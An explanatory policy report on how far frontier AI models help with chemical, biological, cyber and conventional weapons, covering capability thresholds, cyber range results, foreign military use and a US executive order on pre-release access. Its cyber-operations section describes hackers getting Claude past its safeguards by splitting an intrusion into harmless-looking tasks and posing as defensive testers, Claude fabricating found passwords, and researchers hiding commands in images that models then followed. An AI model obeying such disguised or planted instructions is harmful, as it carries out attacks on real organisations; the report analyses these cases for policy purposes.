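- **CB-1** concerns known weapons. A model reaches it if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain and use a chemical or biological weapon capable of catastrophic damage. This wording comes from *CB Threat Models*, a set of notes on Anthropic's policy.
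- **CB-2** concerns novel weapons. A model reaches it if it can functionally replace the rare experts whose scarcity limits the development of such weapons.

According to the same notes, Claude Mythos Preview, from April 2026, had probably crossed CB-1. Anthropic has since treated several other models as having CB-1 capabilities, including Claude Opus 5 in July, Claude Opus 5.5 in September and Claude Sonnet 5.5. It judged that its strongest models, most recently Claude Mythos 5.2 in November, fell short of CB-2.

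Anthropic has been less sure about CB-2. In its June card for Claude Mythos 5, it judged that the model fell short of CB-2 but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It also wrote that, without safeguards, the model could significantly uplift "well-resourced threat actors", so a model can evidently give a capable group serious help and still be below the threshold. Anthropic judged that the later Mythos 5.1 also fell short of CB-2, again with "some uncertainty".

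Anthropic bases its judgments on several kinds of evidence. For Mythos Preview, it listed red-teaming by experts, an uplift trial on virology procedures, a second trial built around a catastrophic biological scenario, and automated tests. None of these can show whether someone would end up with a working weapon, because nobody can ethically run that experiment. According to *Section 2*, from the same set of notes, Mythos Preview also reached the top of the scale on many of the automated tests, and at that point a test can no longer distinguish a somewhat dangerous model from a very dangerous one. Anthropic has therefore moved away from pass-or-fail thresholds toward an overall judgment of risk.

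"Treating" a model as CB-1 is also a precaution, and does not mean that Anthropic measured a given amount of uplift. In 2025, according to a summary of the *System card* for Claude Opus 4, Anthropic could not rule out that the model gave meaningful help with biological weapons, so it applied stricter safeguards. Hong and colleagues then gave Opus 4 and other models to novices and found no significant effect on the core tasks. The trial couldn't rule out a considerable effect either, so Anthropic was not necessarily wrong. But its decision did not show that Opus 4 could turn an undergraduate into a weapons maker.

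The newer CB-1 judgments are probably better founded, because the models are more capable and Anthropic, which previously could not rule out a danger, now judges it likely. But they still rest mainly on what experts think a novice could do with the model's answers. Hong and colleagues planned for about 40 percent of novices with models to succeed, and the experts and forecasters they surveyed predicted 27 percent, but only 5 percent did. People who know how to do laboratory work may underestimate how hard it is for novices.

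A company judging its own product also has a conflict of interest. Anthropic's CB-1 judgments have gone against its short-term interest, since they commit it to more safeguards. Finding that a model had reached CB-2 would presumably hurt that interest more, and Anthropic reports the most doubt about CB-2. Outsiders can't easily check these judgments, because the most informative evidence may be dangerous to publish. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed with Anthropic about Mythos 5.2 but doubted that tests like these would catch a sudden jump in ability before it happened.

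### The 2026 cyber range results

Unlike biologists, testers of cyber abilities can let a model try the whole operation and count how often it succeeds, because a simulated network is harmless to attack and easy to reset. Networks built for this purpose are called cyber ranges.

On December 1, 2026, the AI Security Institute, Britain's testing body for frontier models, published results from its most difficult cyber range so far in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). Zero Energy simulates the office network of an invented company that does sensitive commercial research. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the institute spent five months designing, building and securing the range with the security firm SpecterOps, and that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. The institute had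 deliberately left a weak route for models to find in earlier ranges, but it left none in Zero Energy.

Three OpenAI models attempted the range without human help. The costs are estimates of what it cost to run the model.

| Model | Completed runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol (July 2026) | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

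An unrelated fault cut short a twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra. The fastest run by GPT-6.2 Astra took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. The medians are a better guide to what a user would pay than those figures, which many headlines used.

In April, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, the institute's simulation of a small, weakly defended network with a planted route. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts, and a later version of the model succeeded in 6 of 10, according to the news report *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. Within about eight months, the best result went from occasional success on that easy network to success in every completed run on a much harder one, though the institute says it can't put a precise number on how much harder.

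How the models broke into the network may matter more than their score. The institute reported that both Astra models treated the network as an open research problem, formed and tested hypotheses, and built their own tools, which it had not seen before in its ranges. A defender who has fixed the known vulnerabilities can stop an attacker who only reuses known methods, but that defense is weaker against an attacker who does original research.

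### How far the cyber results apply to real networks

Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) lists several conditions that made the test easier than a real attack. The network had automated security controls but no security team watching for intruders and responding. It was smaller than most corporate networks and had no cloud systems or real users. A setup error also gave the models more access to internal systems at the start than the institute had intended. The models had no passwords, but they began roughly where an attacker would be after gaining a foothold. The results therefore show much more about moving through a network than about getting into one from outside.

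The institute had also turned off the models' cyber safeguards, so ordinary customers could not expect the same results. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra with tighter safeguards and extra vetting for people who want broader access.

Other conditions made the test harder. The models had no internet access during the runs, and the small network offered fewer ways in. The institute called the results "a floor, not a ceiling" and thinks the models can probably do more than it has shown. It plans to test the outside starting point and the foothold separately in the next version of the test, which should show how much the setup error mattered.

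Twelve successes in 12 runs are strong evidence about this one network, since a streak that long would happen only about 5 percent of the time if the true success rate were 78 percent. They are much weaker evidence about networks in general, because every run attacked the same target. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports a broader test by Irregular, a security company working with OpenAI, on 226 challenges built around real systems. GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of them (38 percent), a big improvement in a short time over GPT-5.6 Sol, which solved 34 (15 percent). Neither model solved any at the highest level of difficulty.

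Both sets of results bear on OpenAI's own threshold. OpenAI rates a model "Critical" for cybersecurity if it meets either of two conditions. It can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened, critical real-world systems without human help. Or it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target from only a general goal. OpenAI gave GPT-6.2 Astra this rating when it launched the model in November, and the AI Security Institute says its results support the rating for both Astra models. They fit the second condition well. They say less about the first, because an invented company's office network is not a critical system. (The US government decides which models count as covered frontier models with a separate, classified benchmark.)

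### Model ability, human uplift and actual attacks

The cyber range does not measure uplift as the formula defines it, because the institute tested models working alone and did not report how often human attackers would have succeeded on the same network. An amateur with no hacking skill would have almost no chance against a hardened network, so if a model can do nearly all the work, the uplift is close to the model's own success rate. Uplift for a professional team cannot be estimated without the human success rate, because the team might also have broken in every time. In that case, the uplift in success rate would be zero and the model's advantage would be in time and cost.

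A model that can act on a network by itself turns a user's goal directly into an attack. In biology, a person still has to do the physical work, even if the model knows just as much about the subject, and Hong and colleagues found that much of the model's value disappeared at that step.

Reports of real attacks suggest a slower change than the range results do. On November 24, 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). It attributed much of the rise to widely available hacking software combined with cheap open models or illegally resold access to hosted ones. AI was making attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent, but the agency said attackers were exploiting no new weaknesses and their tools gave them no capability a typical attacker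 lacked.

One likely reason for the gap is that these attackers were using models weaker than the version of GPT-6.2 Astra without safeguards. If so, the reports show what happens when many people use weaker models, and the range shows what may happen when stronger ones spread. The reports also show that the formula misses increases in the number of attempts. If an attacker's chance of success against each target stays at 1 percent, but a model lets them try 10,000 targets instead of 100, the uplift per attempt is zero and the expected number of victims rises from one to 100.

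### Why novice trials are a poor guide to state weapons programs

Much of the concern in US policy is about foreign states, and a trial with novices is badly suited to assessing that risk. A state that already makes a weapon has a success rate near 100 percent, so a model can hardly raise it, but the model could still speed up the work. If a missile program would take 60 months and a model saves 10 percent of that time, the state gets its missile six months earlier, but the formula gives an uplift of zero.

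The finding that models did not help novices much also does not carry over to specialists, who may be best able to use a model's help even though they seem to need it least. Hong and colleagues point out that experts can ask precise questions, recognize wrong answers and fit the useful parts into their work, and that in other studies trained researchers have made faster progress with AI.

Anthropic's CB-2 threshold is more relevant because it concerns expert talent, and the company's statement about Mythos 5 and "well-resourced threat actors" is one of the few direct judgments about adversaries of this kind. But whether a model could stand in for a rare expert matters most to a group that lacks one. For a large state program, it would be more useful to know whether 10 experts with a model can do the work of 20.

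The cyber results are more informative about states, because a state could use this ability in quantity. At the median price, 1,000 attempts by GPT-6.2 Astra would cost about $168,000, less than a year's pay for many skilled operators. A state could then be limited more by its supply of computers and targets than by its supply of hackers. This assumes that real networks are about as vulnerable as the simulated one and that the state has a comparable model without safeguards, neither of which has been established.

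None of these tests covers conventional weapons, such as missiles, drones or armored vehicles, which are most of what defense manufacturers on any side produce. Contractors could run trials on their own engineering teams to get some idea of how much models help with design. Those trials couldn't show what a foreign ministry does with a model on its own closed network, so analysts have to rely on other evidence for that, such as what foreign militaries buy and publish.

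## What foreign militaries have done with available models

Most of the public evidence concerns China, because its military researchers publish papers and its armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), advertise many of their purchases online. Evidence on Russia comes mainly from American companies that have caught hackers using their services. These sources describe many experiments and purchase requests, but the only operations they document in any detail are cyberattacks.

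### Meta's Llama in 2024

*Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use on back of Meta's Llama* (Pomfret and Pang, Reuters, November 1, 2024) describes a paper published that June by six Chinese researchers, some of whom worked at institutes under the PLA's Academy of Military Science. The researchers retrained Llama 2 13B, an open-weight model from Meta with 13 billion parameters, to process intelligence and answer military questions. They called the result ChatBIT and hoped to use it later for strategic planning and command decisions.

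The paper shows, unsurprisingly, that PLA researchers could download and adapt the model, but it is poor evidence that ChatBIT was useful. The researchers claimed that it beat some models roughly 90 percent as capable as GPT-4, but they did not explain how they measured this or say whether ChatBIT had entered service. They had added only 100,000 military dialogue records, which Joelle Pineau, then a vice president at Meta, called "a drop in the ocean". Pomfret and Pang also found a paper by two researchers at AVIC, the state aircraft maker, on using Llama 2 to train strategies for airborne electronic warfare. This was also research, though closer to weapons work.

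Meta's license prohibited military use, and the company called any use by the PLA unauthorized. RSIS (2025), a school of international studies in Singapore, pointed out that a developer can hardly enforce such terms once it has released a model. Meta also argued that one outdated American model mattered little compared with China's own spending on AI, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese researchers build military AI using Meta's open-source Llama model*.

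On November 4, three days after the Reuters story, Meta announced that US defense and national security agencies and their contractors could use Llama despite the prohibition. The announcement described work by Lockheed Martin and Oracle, so Meta had probably been preparing it for some time. The change gave the PLA nothing new, because in practice the prohibition had mainly restrained American contractors, which have lawyers and a reason to comply with a license.

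The reporting rule BIS had proposed that September would not have covered a model like this. By a common rule of thumb, training Llama 2 13B took about 1.6 × 10^23 operations, less than one six-hundredth of the proposed threshold.

### The switch to Chinese models

The PLA wanted military AI before strong Chinese language models were available. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) examined thousands of PLA purchase requests from 2023 and 2024, covering command, surveillance, targeting and related work. After the Chinese company DeepSeek released two strong open-weight models, V3 and R1, around the start of 2025, PLA buyers began asking for DeepSeek by name. *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* (Cheung and Lau, 2025) found dozens of such notices over six months. The Taipei Times (2025) reported that Reuters had seen a dozen tenders that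 year naming DeepSeek and one naming Alibaba's Qwen.

Later buyers named more models. IANS's *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026) summarizes procurement records that two US House committees collected. A May 2026 project required DeepSeek, Qwen, Kimi and MiniMax models to run entirely on an internal military network with no internet access.

A tender shows that someone in the PLA with a budget wanted a product, but not that a supplier delivered one or that it worked. The numbers are also small. The procurement platform posts about 25,000 notices a day, so 50 notices in six months would be roughly one in 90,000. But the PLA presumably does not advertise its most sensitive purchases.

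Contract awards are better evidence, since a supplier has at least agreed to do the work. Cheung and Lau found that private companies had won most of the contracts for DeepSeek tools. One of them, Shanxi 100 Trust, sells computing equipment built mainly on Huawei chips. But in military AI generally, state-owned companies and research institutions with long-standing PLA ties won the most awards, according to CSET's *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion*, which covers 2,857 AI-related awards from 2023 and 2024.

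Some American politicians claim more than these records show. In January 2026 John Moolenaar, chairman of the House Select Committee on China (2026), wrote that DeepSeek was "now integrated into People's Liberation Army (PLA) systems". Three months earlier, Cheung and Lau had called adoption "nascent". Some integration is likely, since contracts have been signed, but the notices don't show how many units use DeepSeek.

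### Planning and intelligence analysis

Many of the requests are for work with documents and data. McFaul and Bresnick report in *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* that in August 2025 a PLA unit asked for a DeepSeek system that could translate, extract key information, write documents, analyze flight paths and compare images. IANS lists an October 2024 notice seeking models from the Chinese developer Zhipu for a military office network, and a January 2026 notice seeking servers to develop a command information system with Qwen and DeepSeek. The PLA has also sought a model to help write medical records.

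These uses resemble those of GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI portal, and are probably the easiest to deliver, because commercial models already translate and summarize well. At least one supplier has moved past the tender stage. China Technosphere's *An Analysis of China's First Military LLM* cites a procurement document in which the company DataExa supplies a training platform based on a large model. DataExa also launched a military AI agent, MilClaw, in March 2026, but the launch doesn't prove that soldiers use it.

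Claims about battle planning are much weaker. *DeepSeek Powers China's Military Drones, Robot Dogs* (2025), a copy of a Reuters story, reports that university researchers said their DeepSeek system assessed 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds, compared with 48 hours for human planners. Reuters could not verify this. Even if the timing is right, the assessments may be wrong. To check, the researchers would need to compare the resulting plans with those of experienced officers. Recorded Future (2025), a security company, reports that PLA researchers have written about the risks of using generative AI for intelligence.

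### Autonomous vehicles

The state arms maker Norinco has shown an autonomous support vehicle that uses DeepSeek, according to Army Recognition's *Chinese army adopts DeepSeek to integrate AI into battlefield operations*. McFaul and Bresnick found a request for a DeepSeek system to command a group of unmanned vehicles, and Reuters found a patent filing from Beihang University on decision-making by drone swarms. Norinco's vehicle is the strongest of these examples because it has been built. But a company chooses the conditions of its own demonstration, so this one may not show how the vehicle would perform under radio jamming and enemy fire.

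Chinese military experts have raised similar doubts. According to Cheung and Lau, experts at the PLA's Army Artillery and Air Defense Academy concluded that R1 was too large for small autonomous platforms. They thought V3 more suitable but found that it sometimes gave dangerous tactical outputs, such as assigning targets too aggressively. V3 actually has as many parameters as R1, which is a reason to read such assessments with care. Evaluators at defense research institutes also reported inconsistent response times and samples too small to support firm conclusions.

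Much of what a military drone needs does not require a frontier model. AsiaOne's *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026) describes a 2024 paper from the PLA's National University of Defense Technology on shrinking an image-processing model to fit on a drone. The drone could then analyze video and support targeting decisions after losing communications, and refusing the PLA access to a chatbot would not prevent this.

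### Weapons engineering

In May 2025 a senior figure at AVIC's Shenyang Aircraft Design Institute, who had worked on the J-15 and J-35 fighters, told Chinese media that his team was using DeepSeek. So weapons designers were using a model in their daily work, not just asking to buy one. But according to Cheung and Lau, he praised its "potential" to provide new research methods and gave no figure for time saved. American officials' claims about faster weapons design also lack such figures.

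Also in May 2025, a PLA laboratory asked for sixteen Nvidia H100 chips to help model electromagnetic and infrared characteristics, presumably how objects appear to radar and heat sensors. McFaul and Bresnick report that it planned to use "DeepSeek-70B" and a Qwen model. DeepSeek-70B was almost certainly a version of Meta's Llama that DeepSeek had retrained on R1's answers. If so, a Chinese weapons laboratory may have used an American open-weight model under a Chinese name, though it could probably have managed with Qwen alone.

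Military researchers have used hosted American models too. AsiaOne reports that PLA Unit 96941 considered outside models unsuitable for classified information, so its researchers trained a Chinese model for closed military networks. They trained it on summaries of software code written by OpenAI's GPT-3.5. AsiaOne describes the unit as working on intelligence and cyber warfare, while Cheung thinks it may belong to the PLA's missile branch, the Rocket Force (*Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use*, 2026). A tool that summarizes code could help people maintain weapons software, but the paper doesn't show that the researchers used it for that.

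Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) lists conventional weapons development among the seven kinds of misuse that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. So people have tried to get help with such weapons from Claude, but that alone does not establish that any state built a better weapon.

### Cyber operations

State-linked hackers have used American models in cyberattacks. In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a campaign that it attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group it calls GTG-1002. The hackers used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, against about 30 targets, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. A few of the intrusions succeeded, according to The Hacker News' *Automated Cyber Espionage Campaign* (2025).

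Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) reports that the hackers split the attack into small tasks that looked harmless and told Claude they were doing defensive testing for a security company. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the work, while people chose targets and approved the main steps. Claude sometimes made things up, such as claiming to have found passwords that did not work, so the hackers had to check its results.

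In September 2026 Anthropic disclosed a Russia-linked campaign against more than 20 government, intelligence, diplomatic and defense organizations. *Anthropic caught Russia-linked spies using Claude in hacking operations* (Martin, 2026) reports that the activity matched Midnight Blizzard, a group that Western agencies attribute to Russia's foreign intelligence service. The hackers had broken into hotel Wi-Fi providers to redirect travelers to computers they controlled. This was espionage by a civilian service, not a military operation.

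Both accounts depend heavily on Anthropic, the only party that can see the conversations. The company has an interest in looking vigilant, but also in not advertising that spies find its product useful. Martin notes that Anthropic published no overall figures on misuse, so outsiders can't tell whether these cases are typical. The people it caught had not used its strongest models, Fable and Mythos, except in one case of illicit distillation (training another model on Claude's answers). Either the restrictions on Fable and Mythos worked or Anthropic missed the people who got around them.

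The PLA also wants AI for its own cyber units. In March 2025, a unit in Anhui Province sought a cyber range that would work with DeepSeek and support "intelligent attack" and "intelligent penetration". The House committees cite a similarly worded notice dated July 10, which may belong to the same project. The committees did not identify a live operation in which the PLA had used DeepSeek. They concluded with "moderate confidence" that repeated visits to Zhipu by people associated with a PLA cyber intelligence unit indicated a channel between the company and the unit. In American intelligence reports, "moderate confidence" usually means the information is plausible but not well corroborated. The committees did not say what the visitors discussed.

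Chinese researchers have also looked for ways to attack models that others use. Cheung describes an experiment at a military-linked university in which researchers hid written commands in pictures of tanks and warships. GPT-4o and two versions of Claude reportedly followed the commands. A military that used such a model to analyze photographs would have to guard against hidden commands.

### Whether these users needed an American model

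The answer differs from case to case:

| Case | American model | Likely substitute | Probable loss without the American model |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatBIT, 2024 | Llama 2 13B, downloaded | Qwen-14B, which Alibaba released in September 2023 | Little |
| Unit 96941's code summaries, 2025 | GPT-3.5, hosted | Chinese models available by 2025 | Some time, if the work began much earlier |
| GTG-1002, 2025 | Claude, hosted | Weaker open-weight models and more human hackers | Speed and number of targets |
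| Russia-linked campaign, 2026 | Claude, hosted | Chinese open-weight models | Convenience and perhaps quality |
| PLA systems using DeepSeek or Qwen | Usually none directly | Not needed | Depends on what those models owe to American chips and models |

The two espionage campaigns are the best evidence that American models still gave state users an advantage over models they could run themselves. A spy who uses Claude lets an American company record the operation, and Anthropic caught both groups. The groups would have had little reason to take that risk if a model on their own computers had worked as well. But they may have found Claude convenient, or underestimated how closely Anthropic was watching. Hackers who use open-weight models privately never appear in Anthropic's reports, so the known cases make states look more dependent on American services than they are.

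The substitutes have also improved quickly. *US AI restrictions face scrutiny as Chinese models gain ground* (Hsiao, 2026) reported in June that Zhipu was narrowing the gap in cybersecurity. By September, an American developer had found that Zhipu's newest open-weight model could build complete cyber exploits about as well as Claude Mythos Preview, according to the House Homeland Security Committee (2026). Five months earlier, Mythos Preview's developer had judged it too dangerous for general release. Russia, Iran and North Korea have no AI companies at this level, but they can download Zhipu's model as easily as the PLA can.

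### Whether denial still slows adversaries

McFaul and Bresnick argue that slowing China's commercial AI companies should also slow the PLA. These companies make China's best models, many of them trained their models on American-designed chips, and the PLA adopts those models. McFaul and Bresnick found hundreds of PLA requests for advanced American chips between 2023 and 2026, which suggests that Chinese substitutes were not always good enough. They acknowledge that they can't tell from the documents how many chips the PLA obtained or how much it uses AI.

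Others think it is too late. William Hannas, an analyst at the same Georgetown center as McFaul and Bresnick, told Reuters in 2024 that he saw no way to keep China "out of the cookie jar" because its best scientists collaborate so much with American ones. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has said that the PLA does not need American chips and could not rely on them. Huang has a commercial interest in selling the chips, and the requests that McFaul and Bresnick found count against his claim that the PLA does not need them. But many PLA documents require domestic technology, which supports his claim that the PLA could not rely on American chips.

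The two sides are partly talking about different restrictions. McFaul and Bresnick argue for limiting chips, which could delay the next Chinese model. Their argument gives much less reason to think that closing a hosted account hurts a military that already has DeepSeek on its own network. Closing accounts could matter indirectly if Chinese developers need American models' answers to train their own models. In a joint advisory, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) call this practice the core of those companies' strategy, while Cheung considers it important but "not decisive".

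If a state cannot build a comparable model itself, denying it access to a hosted one works at most until someone releases an open-weight equivalent. It took about five months for an open-weight model to match Mythos Preview's ability to build exploits. Getting a better engineering assistant five months late would hardly matter to a ten-year fighter program, but a delay that long could matter a great deal in cybersecurity if defenders get the model first and use the time to find and fix the flaws it can exploit.

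## Government testing before release and early access for vetted users

Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on June 2, 2026, is meant to give defenders a head start of this kind. It invites developers to show the government their best cyber models, then give a chosen group of organizations access before anyone else. The order matters to any defense supplier that wants to use a restricted model, because it is the closest thing the United States has to a procedure for deciding who may do so.

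### The procedure in Executive Order 14409

The order, printed in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave agencies 60 days, until August 1, to set up the procedure. It works roughly like this:

1. The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) develop a classified benchmark of AI models' cyber capabilities.
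2. A developer that wants to take part asks the government whether a model it is working on is a "covered frontier model". The NSA director decides, after consulting CISA and White House officials.
3. If the model is covered, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before giving it to anyone else. Terms on confidentiality, security and intellectual property protect the developer.
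4. The developer and the government together select "trusted partners", who get early access.
5. The developer releases the model more widely, if it chooses to. The order sets no rules for this step.

Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* points out that the 30-day period ends when trusted partners get the model, although some accounts describe it as a review before public release. If a developer wanted its partners to start on October 31, the government could have access from October 1. The public might get the model weeks or months later, or never. Thirty days is a maximum, so a developer that gave the government five days would still be following the text.

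The order does not specify what officials should do with this time, but other parts of it suggest an answer. They direct agencies to strengthen their own systems and to create a clearinghouse that coordinates the search for software flaws and the distribution of patches. An agency with early access could use the model to look for flaws in its own networks and start repairing them.

But the order does not say what an official should do after concluding that a model is too dangerous to release. Section 3(c) states that nothing in the section authorizes a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. Just Security argues that the administration could not lawfully have created such a requirement anyway, because the order cites no statute that would allow it.

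Because the NSA tests what a model can do, its threshold can catch efficiently trained models that the 2024 BIS reporting rule would have missed. But the NSA has to wait for companies to come forward, which the BIS rule would have required them to do.

### Why the threshold covers only cyber capabilities

A model that was mediocre at hacking would not be a covered frontier model, even if it gave amateurs serious help with a pathogen or was excellent at designing missiles. This gap may be smaller in practice, because general-purpose models tend to improve at many things at once, and one that is dangerous in biology will often be good at hacking too. But the designation would still not lead to a biology test, and the government would help choose partners who protect software, not people who work on vaccines. Anthropic has judged that several of its models can significantly help with known biological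 or chemical weapons, though the order gives the government no part in such judgments.

There is a reasonable argument for starting with cyber. Early access helps most when defenders can use the model itself to remove the danger, and in cyber they can use it to find software flaws and patch them within weeks. Thirty days is too short to protect people against a biological weapon, so a head start would have to last long enough to develop vaccines or tests, or else safeguards on the model would have to provide the protection. Early access would help even less against a better missile, because the defense might take years to build.

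### From a 90-day draft to a 30-day order

In January 2025, the administration ended the Biden administration's rules on AI. Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, attributes its later change of direction partly to evidence that advanced models were evading their guardrails, and partly to Anthropic's dispute with the Department of Defense over military use and its disclosure that Claude Mythos was highly proficient at finding flaws in existing code. Experts soon realized that other companies, including some in China, had similar capabilities or would have them before long. Restricting one company's model could therefore help for only a limited time, which made repairing the flaws more urgent.

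The government already had some access to unreleased models through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology. According to the consulting firm EY, the administration announced on May 5 that CAISI had made voluntary agreements with several leading developers to get their models before release. The order gives the lead to the Treasury, the NSA and CISA, and only requires them to consult Commerce. EY does not describe CAISI's agreements as limited to cyber capabilities, so they may be the better route for testing biological and chemical risks, if developers agree.

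Trump was due to sign an earlier draft of the order on May 21 but canceled a few hours beforehand. *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the Washington lobbying firm BGR, reports that David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, had raised concerns. The news outlet NOTUS describes an internal debate over whether to get ahead of AI's disruptive effects or regulate lightly. Trump told reporters that the United States was leading China and that he did not want to "get in the way of that lead" (Fortune, 2026).

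The government was originally going to have 90 days with each model. According to Just Security, press reports described the cut to 30 days as critical to overcoming the industry's doubts. Fortune noted that even some people in the industry had expected a longer period.

Developers had good reason to object to 90 days, because they now release new models every few months and a three-month wait could use up much of the time a model is ahead of its competitors. How much the shorter period limits the government depends on what it wants to do. Testing is fairly quick. GPT-6.2 Astra, for example, typically needed less than a day to get through the British AI Security Institute's hardest simulated network. Repairing thousands of real systems takes much longer, so the cut from 90 days to 30 mostly reduced the time for repairs. The trusted-partner stage could make up for this, since it has no fixed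 length.

### The limited release of GPT-5.6

The government asked for a delay before the new procedure was ready. On June 26, more than a month before the benchmark and framework were due, OpenAI previewed GPT-5.6 at the government's request to what it called "a small group of trusted partners". It had told the government who the partners were. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called this "bad news" and wrote that the company had planned an open launch. On July 8, the news site Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light" to release the model broadly. These details come from *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, an article from the left-leaning Center for American Progress that is very critical of the arrangement.

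OpenAI said it had "shared" the partners' participation with the government, which suggests that officials had a weaker role than in the joint selection the order describes. OpenAI may have drawn up the list itself and then passed it on.

Only 12 days separated the preview from the reported approval. That may be enough time to check a model's safeguards or repair a few urgent flaws in software that a partner controls, but a hospital or manufacturer might need several weeks to test a patch before installing it on equipment that has to keep running. Altman did not explain in his message what the government wanted the time for, so it is hard to judge whether 12 days was enough.

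Altman's wording shows that OpenAI would have preferred not to wait. It had also just seen the Commerce Department restrict exports of a competitor's models, Anthropic's Mythos and Fable, on June 12.

### The August framework

The administration finished the voluntary framework in early August and decided not to publish it. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* reports that companies can submit closed models (those whose weights they keep private) for government review under agreed security terms, and that the framework explicitly does not restrict open models once developers have released them. Joseph Hoefer of the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy called it "a pre-release cooperation mechanism" that was never going to be the right tool for Chinese open models. A person familiar with the discussions told Axios that it relies on companies wanting to be in the government's "good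 graces", which China's developers have no reason to care about.

On October 13 the framework was still not public. Conner, who also wrote the Center for American Progress article, says in *The Many Open Questions* (2026) that it was unclear which models the framework covers, who has been allowed to see it, and whether it prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments. In December, Britain's AI Security Institute published tests of GPT-6.2 Astra with the model's cyber safeguards turned off, which it could hardly have done without OpenAI's help. So the framework evidently does not stop all such sharing, at least with a close ally.

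Tucker (2026), in *As AI models break free, White House works with firms*, reported on August 5 that members of Congress had quickly attacked the administration's approach as "ad-hoc", while technology companies were proposing ideas that would keep their federal contracts going. Several senators also wrote to the administration asking for information about the framework.

The benchmark should probably stay secret. If the NSA published its tests, developers could train models to do well or badly on them, and adversaries would learn which abilities worry the agency most. There is less reason to keep the rest secret, since adversaries would learn very little from a timetable, a list of the conditions a trusted partner has to meet, or a description of how a developer can contest a designation.

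### How developers separate users

The order leaves developers to do most of the practical work of controlling access. Two days after Trump signed it, Emil Michael, the Department of Defense's chief technology officer, said at a Washington Post event that he was concerned about the "cyber weapons" companies were releasing, such as Mythos. He said companies had a responsibility to be "careful and thoughtful" about their models' "weaponization potential" (quoted in Stassis, 2026, *AI companies have a responsibility to safeguard models against exploitation*).

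Michael had spent the winter arguing that Anthropic should not restrict the Department's lawful uses of Claude. The two positions are compatible if developers are responsible for what the public and adversaries can do with a model, while the government is responsible for its own conduct. But that division requires developers to distinguish government users from others. It also leaves open how developers should treat defense contractors, private companies that may use the model for both military and civilian work.

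In cybersecurity, a developer often cannot tell a good request from a bad one by reading it. Someone defending a program and someone attacking it both start by looking for flaws. The defender may also need to write working attack code to prove that a flaw is real and that the patch fixes it. A filter strict enough to hinder attackers will therefore hinder defenders too. The alternative is to vary the filter by user, based on who they are and what they do.

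According to Anthropic's November 2026 announcement, Claude Fable 5.2 is available to everyone and has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology. Organizations that work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Claude Mythos 5.2, which is the same model with different safeguards. A bank's security team with access to Mythos could presumably get help with an exploit that Fable would refuse to write.

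This arrangement is much cheaper than training a separate model for each group, and Anthropic can change a customer's access without changing the model. However, it leaves an account check and a set of safeguards as the main barrier between the public and the model's full cyber abilities. An attacker who steals an approved user's login gains that user's access, while one who steals the weights may gain the model's full abilities, whichever name it was sold under.

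Anthropic had started with a narrower approach in April. Through Project Glasswing, it gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organizations, not the public, to find and repair software flaws. Glasswing came before the executive order, so it did not depend on the order's joint selection of partners. It also restricted access to the model itself, which is easier to enforce than different safeguards for different users. Defenders outside the group got no direct help, but they could benefit if a member repaired software they also used.

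This last effect matters when deciding who should get access first. If the maker of a widely used operating system repairs a flaw, millions of users are safer after their next update, whereas a user who finds the same flaw can only report it and wait. A small first group made up of major software companies could therefore protect many users with relatively few accounts. It would do little for software that only one company writes, such as the code inside a military component.

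### A small supplier asks for access

A hypothetical company with 40 employees makes electronic controllers for aircraft fuel pumps and writes its own control software. A larger contractor installs the controllers in a military aircraft. The company wants to use a restricted cyber model to look for flaws in the software before an attacker does.

The company might not qualify for Mythos under the terms Anthropic announced, because it works in neither cybersecurity nor biomedical research. It could instead try to become a trusted partner under the executive order. Section 2 directs CISA to help operators of critical infrastructure, such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities, get access to cybersecurity tools, including covered frontier models "where appropriate". The company could argue that this section covers it, because the government counts the defense industrial base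 as a critical infrastructure sector, but the Federal Register text doesn't mention defense suppliers.

The order also does not define a trusted partner. Just Security cites the law firm A&O Shearman, which noted the lack of criteria and advised companies to approach the relevant agencies "proactively". This is easy for a prime contractor with a Washington office, but the owner of a 40-person company may not know whom to contact.

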